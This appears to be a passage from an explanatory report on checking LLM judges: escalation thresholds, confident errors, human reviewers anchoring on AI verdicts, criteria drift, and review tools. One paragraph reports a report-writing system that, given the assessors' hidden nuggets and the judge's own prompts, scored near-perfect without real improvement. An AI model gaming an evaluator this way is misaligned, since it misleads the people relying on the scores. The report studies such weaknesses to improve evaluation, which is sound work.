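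The other common step before human review is to use a stronger judge. Li and colleagues saved money by passing only the uncertain verdicts of JEV, a cheap judge, to GPT-6. This worked because JEV's confidence indicated where GPT-6 was more accurate. When JEV was at least 90% confident, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the remaining verdicts, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%.

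The right amount of escalation varied widely between tasks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, the system could accept every JEV verdict on RewardBench, but it had to escalate 11% on a test of factual answers and 90% on JudgeBench, which contains harder problems in reasoning, mathematics and code. A team therefore has to set the threshold with labels from its own task.

About 100 labels can be enough if the team allows for chance. In simulations, Li and colleagues chose the cheapest threshold that seemed to lose no more than two points of accuracy. The true loss exceeded two points in roughly 45% of trials. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, the true loss exceeded that limit in only about 5% of trials.

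On one task, no confidence threshold could identify which verdicts needed human review. When JEV checked 200 general responses for made-up claims without any reference text, it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time. Its confidence averaged 91% and was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Escalating to a stronger model would hardly have helped, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels 56% of the time and was even more confident. A team with outputs like these should give the judge reference documents or have people review the outputs. With source documents, JEV agreed with about 70% of labels on summaries, which is better but still weak.

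None of these systems had a person decide the cases the models left unresolved. Their results show how many verdicts a team can accept, but not how well reviewers would handle the rest.

### Disagreement and ignorance

The remaining cases are often hard for people too. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels for each of a set of chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority answer when the system gave a verdict, and 81.5% did when it abstained. A single reviewer's opinion on such a case may therefore be wrong.

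Suppose an LLM judge estimates a 50% chance that an expert would call a reply too blunt. The company's experts may be evenly split, or nearly all of them may agree on the answer but the judge lacks information about the company's standards. Statisticians call uncertainty from disagreement among experts *aleatoric* and uncertainty from missing information *epistemic*. Collecting more human labels reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

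Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two by estimating how experts' labels would be distributed. The method treats the judge's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human labels, then adds any real labels the team has collected. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I

Here m is the current estimate of the distribution of experts' labels, p is the unknown true distribution, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly labels are spread. E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement among experts. I is how much one more label is expected to reveal about p, so it measures the judge's uncertainty about p.

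For example, suppose the judge's prediction counts as much as five human labels, and it predicts an even split on whether each of two replies is too blunt. The first reply has no human labels, so one new label of "too blunt" would raise the estimate from 50% to 58%. The second already has ten labels, evenly split, so the same new label would raise it only to 53%. An expert's time is better spent on the unlabelled reply, even though both replies have the same total uncertainty.

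Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true odds were known. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted its rolls. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the size of the remaining error and only 0.08 with the die's true randomness. The model's stated confidence was misleading, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the odds and 15 when it was detailed enough for almost perfect predictions.

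The second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people on whether one sentence followed from the other. Lail hid most of the labels, then compared rules for choosing a tenth of the pairs for more labelling. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, almost as much as the first rule. The method had found the judge's predictions about equally trustworthy on every pair, so its ranking by ignorance mostly followed the number of labels.

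The full method has therefore worked only on dice. It would also do little for a log with no human labels, unless the judge is much more accurate on some subjects than others. A company can already use a simpler version by asking people to label answers to the types of question that have the fewest labels.

Bachar and colleagues separate uncertain cases more directly, by having the model output the reason it can't decide a case. If evidence is missing, for example because a video has no transcript, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the team revises the policy, which may settle many similar cases at once. The model's reasons may be wrong, so a team should check a sample before using them to route cases.

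Some disputed cases still need a person because somebody must take responsibility for the outcome. Even if two experienced employees would disagree about whether a customer deserves a refund, the company has to pay it or refuse. A manager who settles the case is making a decision for the company, which doesn't necessarily mean the LLM judge's verdict was wrong.

### Confident errors

The main weakness of all these methods is that nobody reviews a verdict when the judge is confident but wrong. The share of errors missed this way depends on the judge. Li and colleagues found that, with a 90% confidence threshold, 21% of JEV's errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench would go unreviewed. The figures were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A more accurate judge can leave a larger share of its errors unreviewed.

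Persuasive writing can make confident errors more common. When the better answer was also more elaborate, 1.5% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. If a chatbot writes long, polished but incorrect answers, many of them could get past both the judge and the confidence threshold.

Using several judges doesn't solve this, because they may agree for the same wrong reason. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 judges and ranked the majority verdicts by risk. The risk score combines how evenly the panel is split, how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' answers predict, and, where the data allow, how much verdicts change with the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric. It ranked errors better than four simpler measures on all five benchmarks, but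 between 6% and 24% of the verdicts in the half it ranked safest were still wrong.

A team can estimate how many confident errors it is missing by having people review a random sample of the accepted verdicts. Some teams building AI agents already do this. Escalated cases can't provide this estimate, because the error rate among uncertain verdicts doesn't show the rate among confident ones.

Suppose the company accepts 7,000 verdicts and its reviewers check 200 of them for $400. If four are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. Between about 40 and 350 of the accepted verdicts are therefore probably wrong, and the reviewers have corrected four of them.

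By the break-even rule, these reviews lose money, because at a 2% error rate each one costs $2 and prevents $0.40 of harm. The company pays for them to learn about the other 6,800 verdicts. If 12% of the sample had been wrong, the company would have learned that its confidence threshold was too low and that reviewing every accepted verdict would save money, as long as reviewers caught nearly all the errors.

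The errors can also reveal a pattern. If three of the four concern the same refund rule, the company can correct the judge's instructions or send every answer about that rule to a person. It might never have noticed this if it had reviewed only uncertain cases.

A random audit often misses rare errors. A sample of 200 accepted verdicts has an 87% chance of including an error that affects 1% of them, but only an 18% chance if the error affects 0.1%. The company can sample more heavily from the types of answer where mistakes do more harm, provided it gives those cases less weight when it estimates the overall error rate.

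For the most expensive mistakes, neither a confidence score nor an audit may be enough. If a wrong verdict costs $500 and a review costs $2, the company should accept a verdict only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.4%. To confirm an error rate that low with 95% confidence, the company would need about 750 labelled examples on which the judge made no errors. Until it has that evidence, it should send every answer with this much at stake to a person, however high the judge's confidence score.

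## Do people who check a judge's verdicts catch its errors?

In the most common form of human checking, the LLM judge grades an output first, and a reviewer then confirms or corrects the verdict. Reviewers catch some of the judge's errors, but probably fewer than they would if they graded the outputs without seeing its verdicts, because a wrong verdict can mislead them. A team that overlooks this will overestimate r, the share of errors that reviewers catch, in the break-even rule for escalation.

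### Anchoring

Anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, happens when an answer people have already seen pulls their judgement towards it. An anchored reviewer may read the output carefully and disagree with the judge, but still not move far enough from its verdict. Rubber-stamping is more extreme, because the reviewer accepts the verdict without examining it.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if the person or the AI judges first. The researchers gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

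About half of the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement of high, medium or low. The others gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. The table shows the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong.

| | AI's rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was right | 36.8% | 66.2% |
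| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Ended up with the AI's wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were much more accurate than people who saw it first, but they lost most of that lead once they saw the rating. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 (66%) were right initially and only 32 (43%) were right after seeing the rating. Among those who saw the rating first, 34% were right, which is not significantly different from 43%.

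Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's wrong rating, but 67 settled on "medium", which the researchers also counted as wrong. A reviewer who can only pass or fail an output has no middle option, so these figures don't show how many wrong verdicts such a reviewer would overturn.

When the AI was right, seeing its rating first helped. Of the people who did, 63% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. In a second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer statements, this benefit disappeared but the harm from wrong ratings remained. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who saw its rating first put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100, compared with 18 for those who judged first. Once both groups had seen the wrong ratings, about 30% of each were right on all three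 cases the AI got wrong.

The participants were members of the public, and nobody told them that the AI was wrong a third of the time. Professional reviewers might be less swayed by its errors, or they might defer more to a judge that is usually right.

Large errors aren't necessarily easier to catch. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people monitored an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of estimates, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones, and they made smaller adjustments to the least accurate quarter.

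Warning reviewers that a judge can be wrong is easy but may not help much while they can see its advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an experiment in which people classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. On the images that the AI got wrong, people working alone made errors 4% of the time. The error rate was 35% with the AI's advice, and 32% with the advice and a warning that it could be wrong. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when the error rates on the same kind of image were 24% without it and 15% with it.

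### Labelling with an LLM's suggestions in view

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled quotes from community conversations by theme, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Some worked without AI suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted in the form.

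The suggestions did not save time. On the main set of quotes, people working alone took an average of 54 seconds per quote, and people with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79 seconds, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on simple questions that tested their understanding.

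People's labels changed considerably when they could see GPT-4's suggestions. When five people labelled each quote without seeing them, a majority chose only 40% of the suggested labels. That rose to 81% to 87% when the suggestions were visible, whether or not the interface said they came from AI. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 of the 200 quotes when people worked without suggestions and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. An analyst using the labels made with suggestions could therefore report a common motive for vaccination that independent readers had rarely found.

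The experiment shows that the new labels were no longer independent of the model. It doesn't prove that they were worse, because people often disagreed about these themes even without suggestions.

Assistance has saved time on other tasks. *AnnoABSA* (2026) describes a small test of a tool for labelling opinions in reviews, in which LLM suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. It also cites savings of 36% for labelling X-rays and 73% for finding propaganda in tweets. But faster labelling only helps if the labels are still right, and a reviewer can save the most time by accepting every suggestion.

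People do not always accept an LLM's suggestions. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators used such suggestions while marking the roles that words play in the meaning of a sentence. They accepted only 6.6% of the suggestions unchanged and discarded 19.7%. The suggestions saved little time but led to more annotations and more varied ones.

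The closest case to checking a judge comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly comparison of search systems run by the US standards institute NIST. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and NIST's assessors grade whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. The assessors matched GPT-4o's verdict 56% of the time when they graded from scratch and 72% when they could see that verdict. The two conditions covered different topics, so the assessors' anchoring on the verdict may not explain all of the increase.

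In this case, the assessors' move towards the judge's verdicts may have improved the labels. Another person graded 537 of the disagreements without seeing either verdict. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. The assessors had often missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. But because the check covered only disagreements, it could not measure how many of GPT-4o's errors the assessors had accepted.

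### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's work reviewers should see. Their AI searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and was right on 87.7%, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of crowdworkers. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

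The researchers then showed different groups of reviewers different parts of the AI's output. On the uncertain sentences, reviewers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for reviewers without help. When the AI was wrong, reviewers who saw all three did significantly worse than those without help. Seeing only the verdict had a smaller effect, and the drop in accuracy when the verdict was wrong was not statistically significant.

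Showing reviewers the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. These reviewers were right 79% of the time when the AI was right and 64% when it was wrong, compared with 71% and 62% without help. When several of them voted on each uncertain sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

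In a later round, after reviewers had gained practice, the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A company that designs its review screen around new staff should therefore test it again once those staff have experience.

### How checked verdicts inflate agreement

Suppose a judge grades 100 outputs and gets 20 wrong. Reviewers see each verdict, overturn half of the wrong ones and leave the right ones alone. The final labels now match the judge's on 90 outputs, so the judge appears 90% accurate when it is 80% accurate. In general, the judge's apparent error rate is its true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch.

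The problem grows if the team uses these labels to improve the judge, for example by adding them to its prompt as examples. The labels include the 10 errors that reviewers missed. When scored against them, a revised judge that matched every label would get 100% despite being wrong on 10 outputs, and the team would choose it over a judge that got all 100 right and scored 90%.

Anchored labels also weaken the statistical corrections that depend on them. If the customer-service company's reviewers had seen the judge's verdicts and corrected half of its errors of each kind, the judge's agreement would have appeared to be 94% instead of 88%, and its specificity 78% instead of 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then have lowered the judge's score from 84% to 82%, although the true score was 80%.

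Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation on real labels. GPT-4's suggestions had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people working alone, but the same suggestions scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen them. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, also with no change in its output.

A low rate of corrections is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that few edits can mean either an accurate model or careless review. Corrections can also be wrong. In a study of hospital quality measures described in the same paper, nearly half of the discrepancies between AI and human reviewers were human errors.

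### Dietz's two warnings

The computer scientist Laura Dietz argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that both usual ways of involving people in LLM evaluation go wrong. If reviewers see the verdict first, they tend to rubber-stamp it. If they don't see it, they have to reduce a long answer and a complex rubric to one number without help. They get tired, overlook details and interpret the rubric differently, and their criteria change as they grade (criteria drift).

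Dietz overstates the first warning. She cites Agudo and colleagues as showing that people usually agree blindly with a wrong judge, but only 17% of participants in their first experiment accepted the AI's wrong rating. Their results support the weaker claim that a wrong verdict makes people less accurate even when they reject it. The second warning fits the experience of the InstructAI team, whose experts found grading whole conversations too tedious.

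Dietz proposes that people decide what information matters and the LLM looks for it. Each required piece of information is called a nugget. For a question about returning shoes, the company's nuggets might include the 30-day deadline and the need for a receipt. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a prototype that works as follows:

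1. An expert reads outputs in random order, without the names of the systems that wrote them, and highlights important passages or writes notes.
2. An LLM turns each note into a clearly worded question, which the expert can edit. It may not add nuggets of its own.
3. The expert marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
4. The LLM shows which outputs contain the nugget, so the expert can reword it if it matches too much or too little.
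5. The LLM checks every output against the full list, and the expert examines the resulting scores and ranking.

This avoids anchoring on a verdict, because the expert acts first, but it may introduce other biases. An expert who works from existing outputs may not think of a fact that all of them omit. In the last step, the expert can also change the weights until the ranking matches a first impression. Dietz reports no user study, so it is unknown whether experts using the prototype produce better evaluations than experts who grade answers directly.

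*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), which also used TREC data, tested whether an LLM can do the matching. Assessors wrote nuggets for 20 topics and checked answers against them by hand, then GPT-4o checked the same nuggets. The assessors found 34% of them fully present and 4% partly present, while GPT-4o found 25% and 18%. GPT-4o applied a noticeably different standard, although Dietz calls LLMs very reliable at this task in *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*. The Google DeepMind judge's close agreement with experts on explicit criteria suggests that newer models may do better.

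Assessors took about 2.5 hours per topic to write nuggets by hand, and about one hour to edit a list drafted by GPT-4o. When the researchers automated both the writing and the matching, the resulting ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from edited nuggets, on a subset of 20 topics, and 0.73 with the ranking from hand-written ones. They suggest that GPT-4o's drafts may have anchored the assessors who edited them. Within single topics, the correlations averaged at most 0.54, so fully automatic scores are a poor guide to individual answers.

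TREC has since used both approaches. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), assessors edit machine-written nuggets. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an arrangement closer to Dietz's. In RAGTIME, people curate the nuggets and match them to short reports, while a Llama model matches them to long ones.

Human-written nuggets protect an evaluation only while they stay secret. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a report-writing system the nuggets that assessors had written for 19 requests, and its coverage of them rose by 44% to 59%. When the system also used the judge's own prompts to filter its sentences, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. The researchers did not consider this a real improvement. A system could get part of the same effect by guessing the nuggets, which is easier when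 an LLM drafted them.

The method also suits evaluations that can reuse each list for many answers. The 2024 TREC study used each list for 45 systems, so 2.5 hours of writing came to about three minutes per answer. The customer-service company could reuse lists for common questions about refunds and delivery, but writing one for every unusual question in its log would take far longer than reading the answers. A list also covers only what its writers anticipated, so an answer could contain every required fact and still promise a discount that doesn't exist.

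### The cost of each remedy

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, recommend testing reviewers by planting wrong verdicts in their work, as some security organisations do with their staff. They also suggest rewarding reviewers who find errors, comparing labels made blind with labels made after seeing the judge's verdict, and splitting complex grading into smaller steps. The table compares these methods with asking reviewers to grade before they see the verdict.

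| Remedy | Extra human work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grade before seeing the verdict | Recording a grade, then looking again at disagreements | Agudo and colleagues found better first judgements, but most of the advantage disappeared once people saw the wrong rating |
| Hide the verdict on a random subset | Little, if people would review those cases anyway | Thakur and colleagues compared hidden and visible verdicts, but on different topics |
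| Plant known errors | One review per planted case, plus the work of preparing it | Dietz and colleagues propose it but do not test it |
| Ask smaller questions | Hours of expert time to write each list | TREC studies test the matching, but Dietz's prototype has no user study |

Grading before seeing the judge's verdict adds little work, because the reviewer has to read the output anyway. The team should keep that first grade, since people may abandon a correct judgement after seeing the verdict. The judge can then serve as a second opinion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled more than 10,000 texts for clues about their authors, annotators saw the model's labels only after giving their own. In a set of texts chosen for disagreements, the annotators' original labels were nearly always right but often included only about half of those that applied. The model found some of the clues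 they had missed.

A team can measure how strong the anchoring is by hiding the judge's verdicts on a random subset of outputs. Suppose reviewers disagree with the judge on 10% of 200 outputs when they see its verdict and on 20% of another 200 when they don't (illustrative figures). That gap is too large to plausibly be chance, and it suggests that reviewers accept about half of the verdicts they would otherwise reject. With only 50 outputs in each group, the same gap could easily be chance. For a calibration set, the team should hide every verdict, much as EvaluLLM did by collecting users' choices before showing how often the judge agreed.

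A team can measure r directly by planting errors, because it knows which verdicts are wrong. At $2 per review, 100 planted errors cost $200, and if reviewers catch 50, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. With 20 planted errors and 10 caught, the range widens to about 27% to 73%. Randomly reversed verdicts may be easier to spot than the judge's real mistakes, which often involve outputs that look right. The team should therefore plant errors the judge has made before, and it must remove the planted verdicts from its results.

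When a reviewer and the judge still disagree, Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party decide, though they did not test this. Suppose the company pays reviewers $2 per answer to check 1,000 escalated answers. The reviewers grade each answer before seeing the judge's verdict, and they disagree with the judge on 300. Sending those 300 to a second reviewer would add $600 to the original $2,000. The second reviewer should either see both grades without knowing which came from the judge, or grade the answer before seeing either.

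## Which tools and workflows help people find a judge's errors?

People usually check a judge through software, and what the screen shows affects which errors they notice. Three research tools involve different tasks. With EvalGen, people grade a sample of outputs, and the software keeps the automatic checks that best match their grades. With EvalAssist, they write a criterion, run the judge on a few outputs and revise the criterion until they are satisfied. With Evalet, they check the judge's assessments of short passages. Only the Evalet study counted the problems people found in the judge's evaluations, and none of the three tested whether people relied on the judge more appropriately afterwards.

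### EvalGen

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen for developers who want to test a prompt on many inputs. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and proposes criteria, such as a word limit or a ban on personal information. The developer edits them and chooses whether code or an LLM judge should test each one.
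2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Each is a short program or a prompt for a judge, and returns pass or fail.
3. While the software generates and runs these candidates, the developer marks outputs good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the developer's grades.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match the grades, both individually and as a set.

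Developers can also grade at least five outputs before they see any proposed criteria.

The report card shows the share of bad outputs that the checks reject (their specificity) and the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject (one minus their sensitivity).

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses criteria without human help. They gave EvalGen 16 grades per task and SPADE a grade for every output. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 outputs from medical conversations, EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five, but each caught only 9 of the 27 bad outputs, so even the best available checks may be poor.

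The report card is probably too optimistic, because EvalGen picks the best of several candidates using the same grades it then reports. It also chooses which outputs to show partly by how likely each one is to be bad, so the grades do not come from a simple random sample.

Nine practitioners tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, on a task that extracted well-known names from 100 tweets. Eight were pleased with the suggested criteria, but the group was less sure that the finished checks matched their grades. Their answers on that question ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

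After running the checks on all 100 outputs, eight of the nine participants mainly examined outputs that had failed a check. This can reveal good outputs that the check wrongly rejected, but not bad outputs that passed. In the customer-service company's sample, the judge passed 32 bad answers and failed 16 good ones, so reviewing only the failed answers would miss two-thirds of its errors. A tool could help by also showing a random selection of passed outputs.

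### Criteria drift

Participants were often unsure of the criteria they needed to grade the outputs, and grading changed those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and observed two forms of it, each in five of the nine participants.

People may add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, or reinterpret one they already have. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink a ban on hashtags after noticing that the model sometimes listed "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

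When reviewers' standards drift, their earlier labels can become wrong. Suppose the company's reviewers grade 50 answers about returns, then decide that a good answer must mention the receipt. If they had passed 10 answers that didn't mention it, a judge that applies the new rule perfectly will disagree with those 10 labels and appear only 80% accurate. One EvalGen participant marked outputs bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, which keeps the labels uniform but preserves a standard the person no longer holds.

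A team can't finish its human grading in advance, because people discover some criteria only by reading outputs, and a new prompt or model can produce failures that earlier outputs didn't contain. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, though their sessions were too short to test this. Reviewers should expect to grade in rounds, revisiting earlier labels whenever a criterion changes.

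Grading each criterion separately would reduce regrading. If only the receipt rule changes, reviewers can recheck that one criterion instead of regrading every answer. Several participants asked for this feature. EvalGen's single thumbs-down also doesn't show which criterion an output failed, so the software has little information for choosing a check for each one.

A change in criteria isn't always an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, and raises the question of whether this is genuine drift or a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have corrected an unreasonable standard or excused a mistake because it was common. One way to tell is to ask someone who hasn't read the outputs whether the new rule makes sense.

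A team can also measure drift in its reviewers' standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated a control idea in two waves, and the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea from their later ratings of other ideas. The company could mix 20 old answers into a new batch. If its reviewers passed 16 of them the first time and 12 the second, their standard has probably become stricter.

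*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes Attune, a tool that scores texts such as student essays and patient records using criteria it derives from the data. A model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons, which the software turns into scores, criteria and scoring rules. The user can edit a rule or drag a text to a different score, and the next round of scoring must be consistent with that correction. On 86 simulated patient records, Attune matched the expert scores 60% of the time before any corrections, compared with 36% for an ordinary prompt. When both were given the official scoring rules, Attune matched 86% of the time and the prompt 78%.

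Attune may make criteria seem settled too soon. Eight experts in fields such as law and medicine used it for 35 to 40 minutes each. They quickly came to trust the criteria and rarely returned to them after a first inspection, though Chopra and colleagues did not measure over-reliance. Each expert labelled only three to eight texts to check the scores. Even if the scores matched all eight of an expert's labels, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 63%.

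### EvalAssist

IBM's EvalAssist focuses on the judge's instructions. It follows Pan and colleagues' advice to refine criteria on a small sample before grading a full dataset. Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025) report in *EvalAssist* that more than 700 people at IBM had used the tool.

In EvalAssist, the user writes a criterion, such as "Is the email inclusive?", and the possible answers. They then choose a judge model and enter a few outputs and, optionally, the verdict they expect for each. After the judge runs, the screen shows its verdict beside the expected one, with a short explanation. Once satisfied, the user exports the criterion and applies it to the full dataset. EvalAssist can also compare outputs in pairs and rank them by how often they win.

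EvalAssist checks for position bias by running each judgement twice, with the answer options or the two outputs in a different order. If the verdict changes, it shows a red warning. The warning is a useful sign of uncertainty, but a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues tested the tool with 15 IBM practitioners in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024). Each used both direct scoring and pairwise comparison to judge article summaries, emails about an office party and answers to questions about company policy. Verdicts changed with the order in 35% of evaluation runs, although the paper gives the total as 131 runs in one place and 196 in another. The judges were open models from 2024 or earlier, so the rate may differ for current ones. One participant treated the warning as a reason to simplify and reword the criteria.

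Participants ran the judge an average of 0.72 more times per task with direct scoring than with pairwise comparison, and rated its explanations 0.73 points more helpful on a five-point scale. Trust and mental workload did not differ significantly between the two methods. Seven people preferred direct scoring, four preferred pairwise comparison, and the other four wanted both or said it depended on the task. Those who preferred direct scoring liked having more control. One pointed out that a ranking still puts something first when every output is bad. Those who preferred pairwise comparison found it easier to write criteria for tasks such as summarisation, where quality is hard to define.

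These results are weak evidence about which method helps people find errors. The researchers suggest that participants ran the judge more often with direct scoring because they felt more engaged, but participants may have needed more attempts. The explanations for pairwise verdicts were in a pop-up window that participants often overlooked, so a better layout might remove that difference. The researchers conclude that people and the judge agreed more closely with direct scoring, but they found only a marginal difference between tasks and report none between methods.

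A more serious problem is that users can raise agreement without improving the judge. Some participants changed their expected verdicts midway to match the judge's, often because its explanation had convinced them. One said that the judge was "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". The judge may have been more accurate, or its answer may have anchored the participant, but the screen shows agreement in both cases. Teams using such a tool should save their original expected verdicts and review every later change.

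Testing on a few similar outputs often led participants to make their criteria so specific that they worked for summaries of one article but would not have worked for another. Participants also disagreed about what the criteria meant. Some thought an inclusive email should mention many holidays, while others thought it should mention none. The judge could agree perfectly with either group, so a team needs to settle such differences before it tries to match the judge to anyone's ratings.

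### Evalet

Evalet (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets people check smaller pieces of the judge's work. With only an overall score, such as 3 out of 5 for an advertisement's emotional effect, a reviewer has to read the whole text and the judge's explanation to work out why the judge gave that score.

In Evalet, the judge picks out the passages in an output that matter for a criterion. It labels what each one does, rates it positive or negative, and gives a reason. For example, in an explanation of immune cells for a child, it might label the phrase "shooting their special microscopic guns" as war imagery and rate it negative for age appropriateness. The output's score is the share of these passages rated positive.

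The software then groups passages that play a similar role, even if they use different words, and shows them on a map. This helps a reviewer notice when the judge treats similar passages differently. In one example, the judge praised a metaphor in one advertisement but marked down a metaphor in another as unoriginal. The reviewer can correct a rating or tell the judge to ignore that kind of passage, then run the evaluation again.

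Kim and colleagues tested Evalet with ten people who had worked on LLM projects. They compared two interfaces, one showing ratings and reasons for each passage and the other showing an overall score and explanation for each output. Each person reviewed 100 short horror stories with one interface and 100 advertisements with the other. They had 15 minutes with each to list problems with the outputs and with the judge's evaluations.

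| Average per person | Passage by passage | Overall score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the judge's evaluations | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Problems found in the outputs | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in being able to fix the output problems (1–7) | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Perceived workload (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Times they opened a full output | 21 | 34 |

With passage-level judgements, people found 48% more cases where the evaluations were inconsistent or differed from their own opinion. With overall scores, some participants accepted evaluations they hadn't examined closely. Others ignored the judge's explanations and read the outputs themselves, which takes up much of the time a judge is supposed to save. Most still used the scores to decide what to read, often choosing outputs that scored 0% or 100%, so they could easily have missed errors in outputs with scores in between.

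Participants found almost the same total number of problems with passages (6.1) as with overall scores (5.9), so Evalet may have shifted their attention from the outputs to the judge. The drop in output problems was not statistically significant, but with ten participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also said that the passage view made them lose sight of the "bigger picture", such as whether a story held together. Shifting attention to the judge would help a team that wants to test its judge more than one that wants to improve its chatbot.

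Finding a problem did not always make it easier to fix. In a second exercise, participants had ten minutes to correct two known faults in the judge. On the advertisements, corrections worked in 77% of test cases for participants using passages and 73% for those using overall scores. On the horror stories, the figures were 25% and 38%. Passages were sometimes several sentences long when only one phrase was relevant, so adding the whole passage as an example could mislead the judge. Only five people used each interface on each task, so these differences are uncertain.

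### Passages the judge never shows

Checking passages works only for those the judge has picked out. Kim and colleagues tested how well judges find the right passages, using 402 machine-written texts in which people had marked errors. Evalet's method found 90% of the sentences that most annotators had marked, compared with 84% for a judge that gave an overall score first and then picked out passages.

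A reviewer who checks only the passages the judge highlights will miss the tenth of errors that aren't highlighted. If a set of answers contained 1,000 bad sentences, the reviewer would never see about 100 of them. If the reviewer spots 80% of the highlighted errors, the overall catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Finding the errors that aren't highlighted requires reading some outputs in full.

Omissions are even harder to find because there is no sentence to highlight when, for example, a chatbot doesn't tell a customer about the refund deadline. A list of required facts, like Dietz's nuggets, is better suited to catching them.

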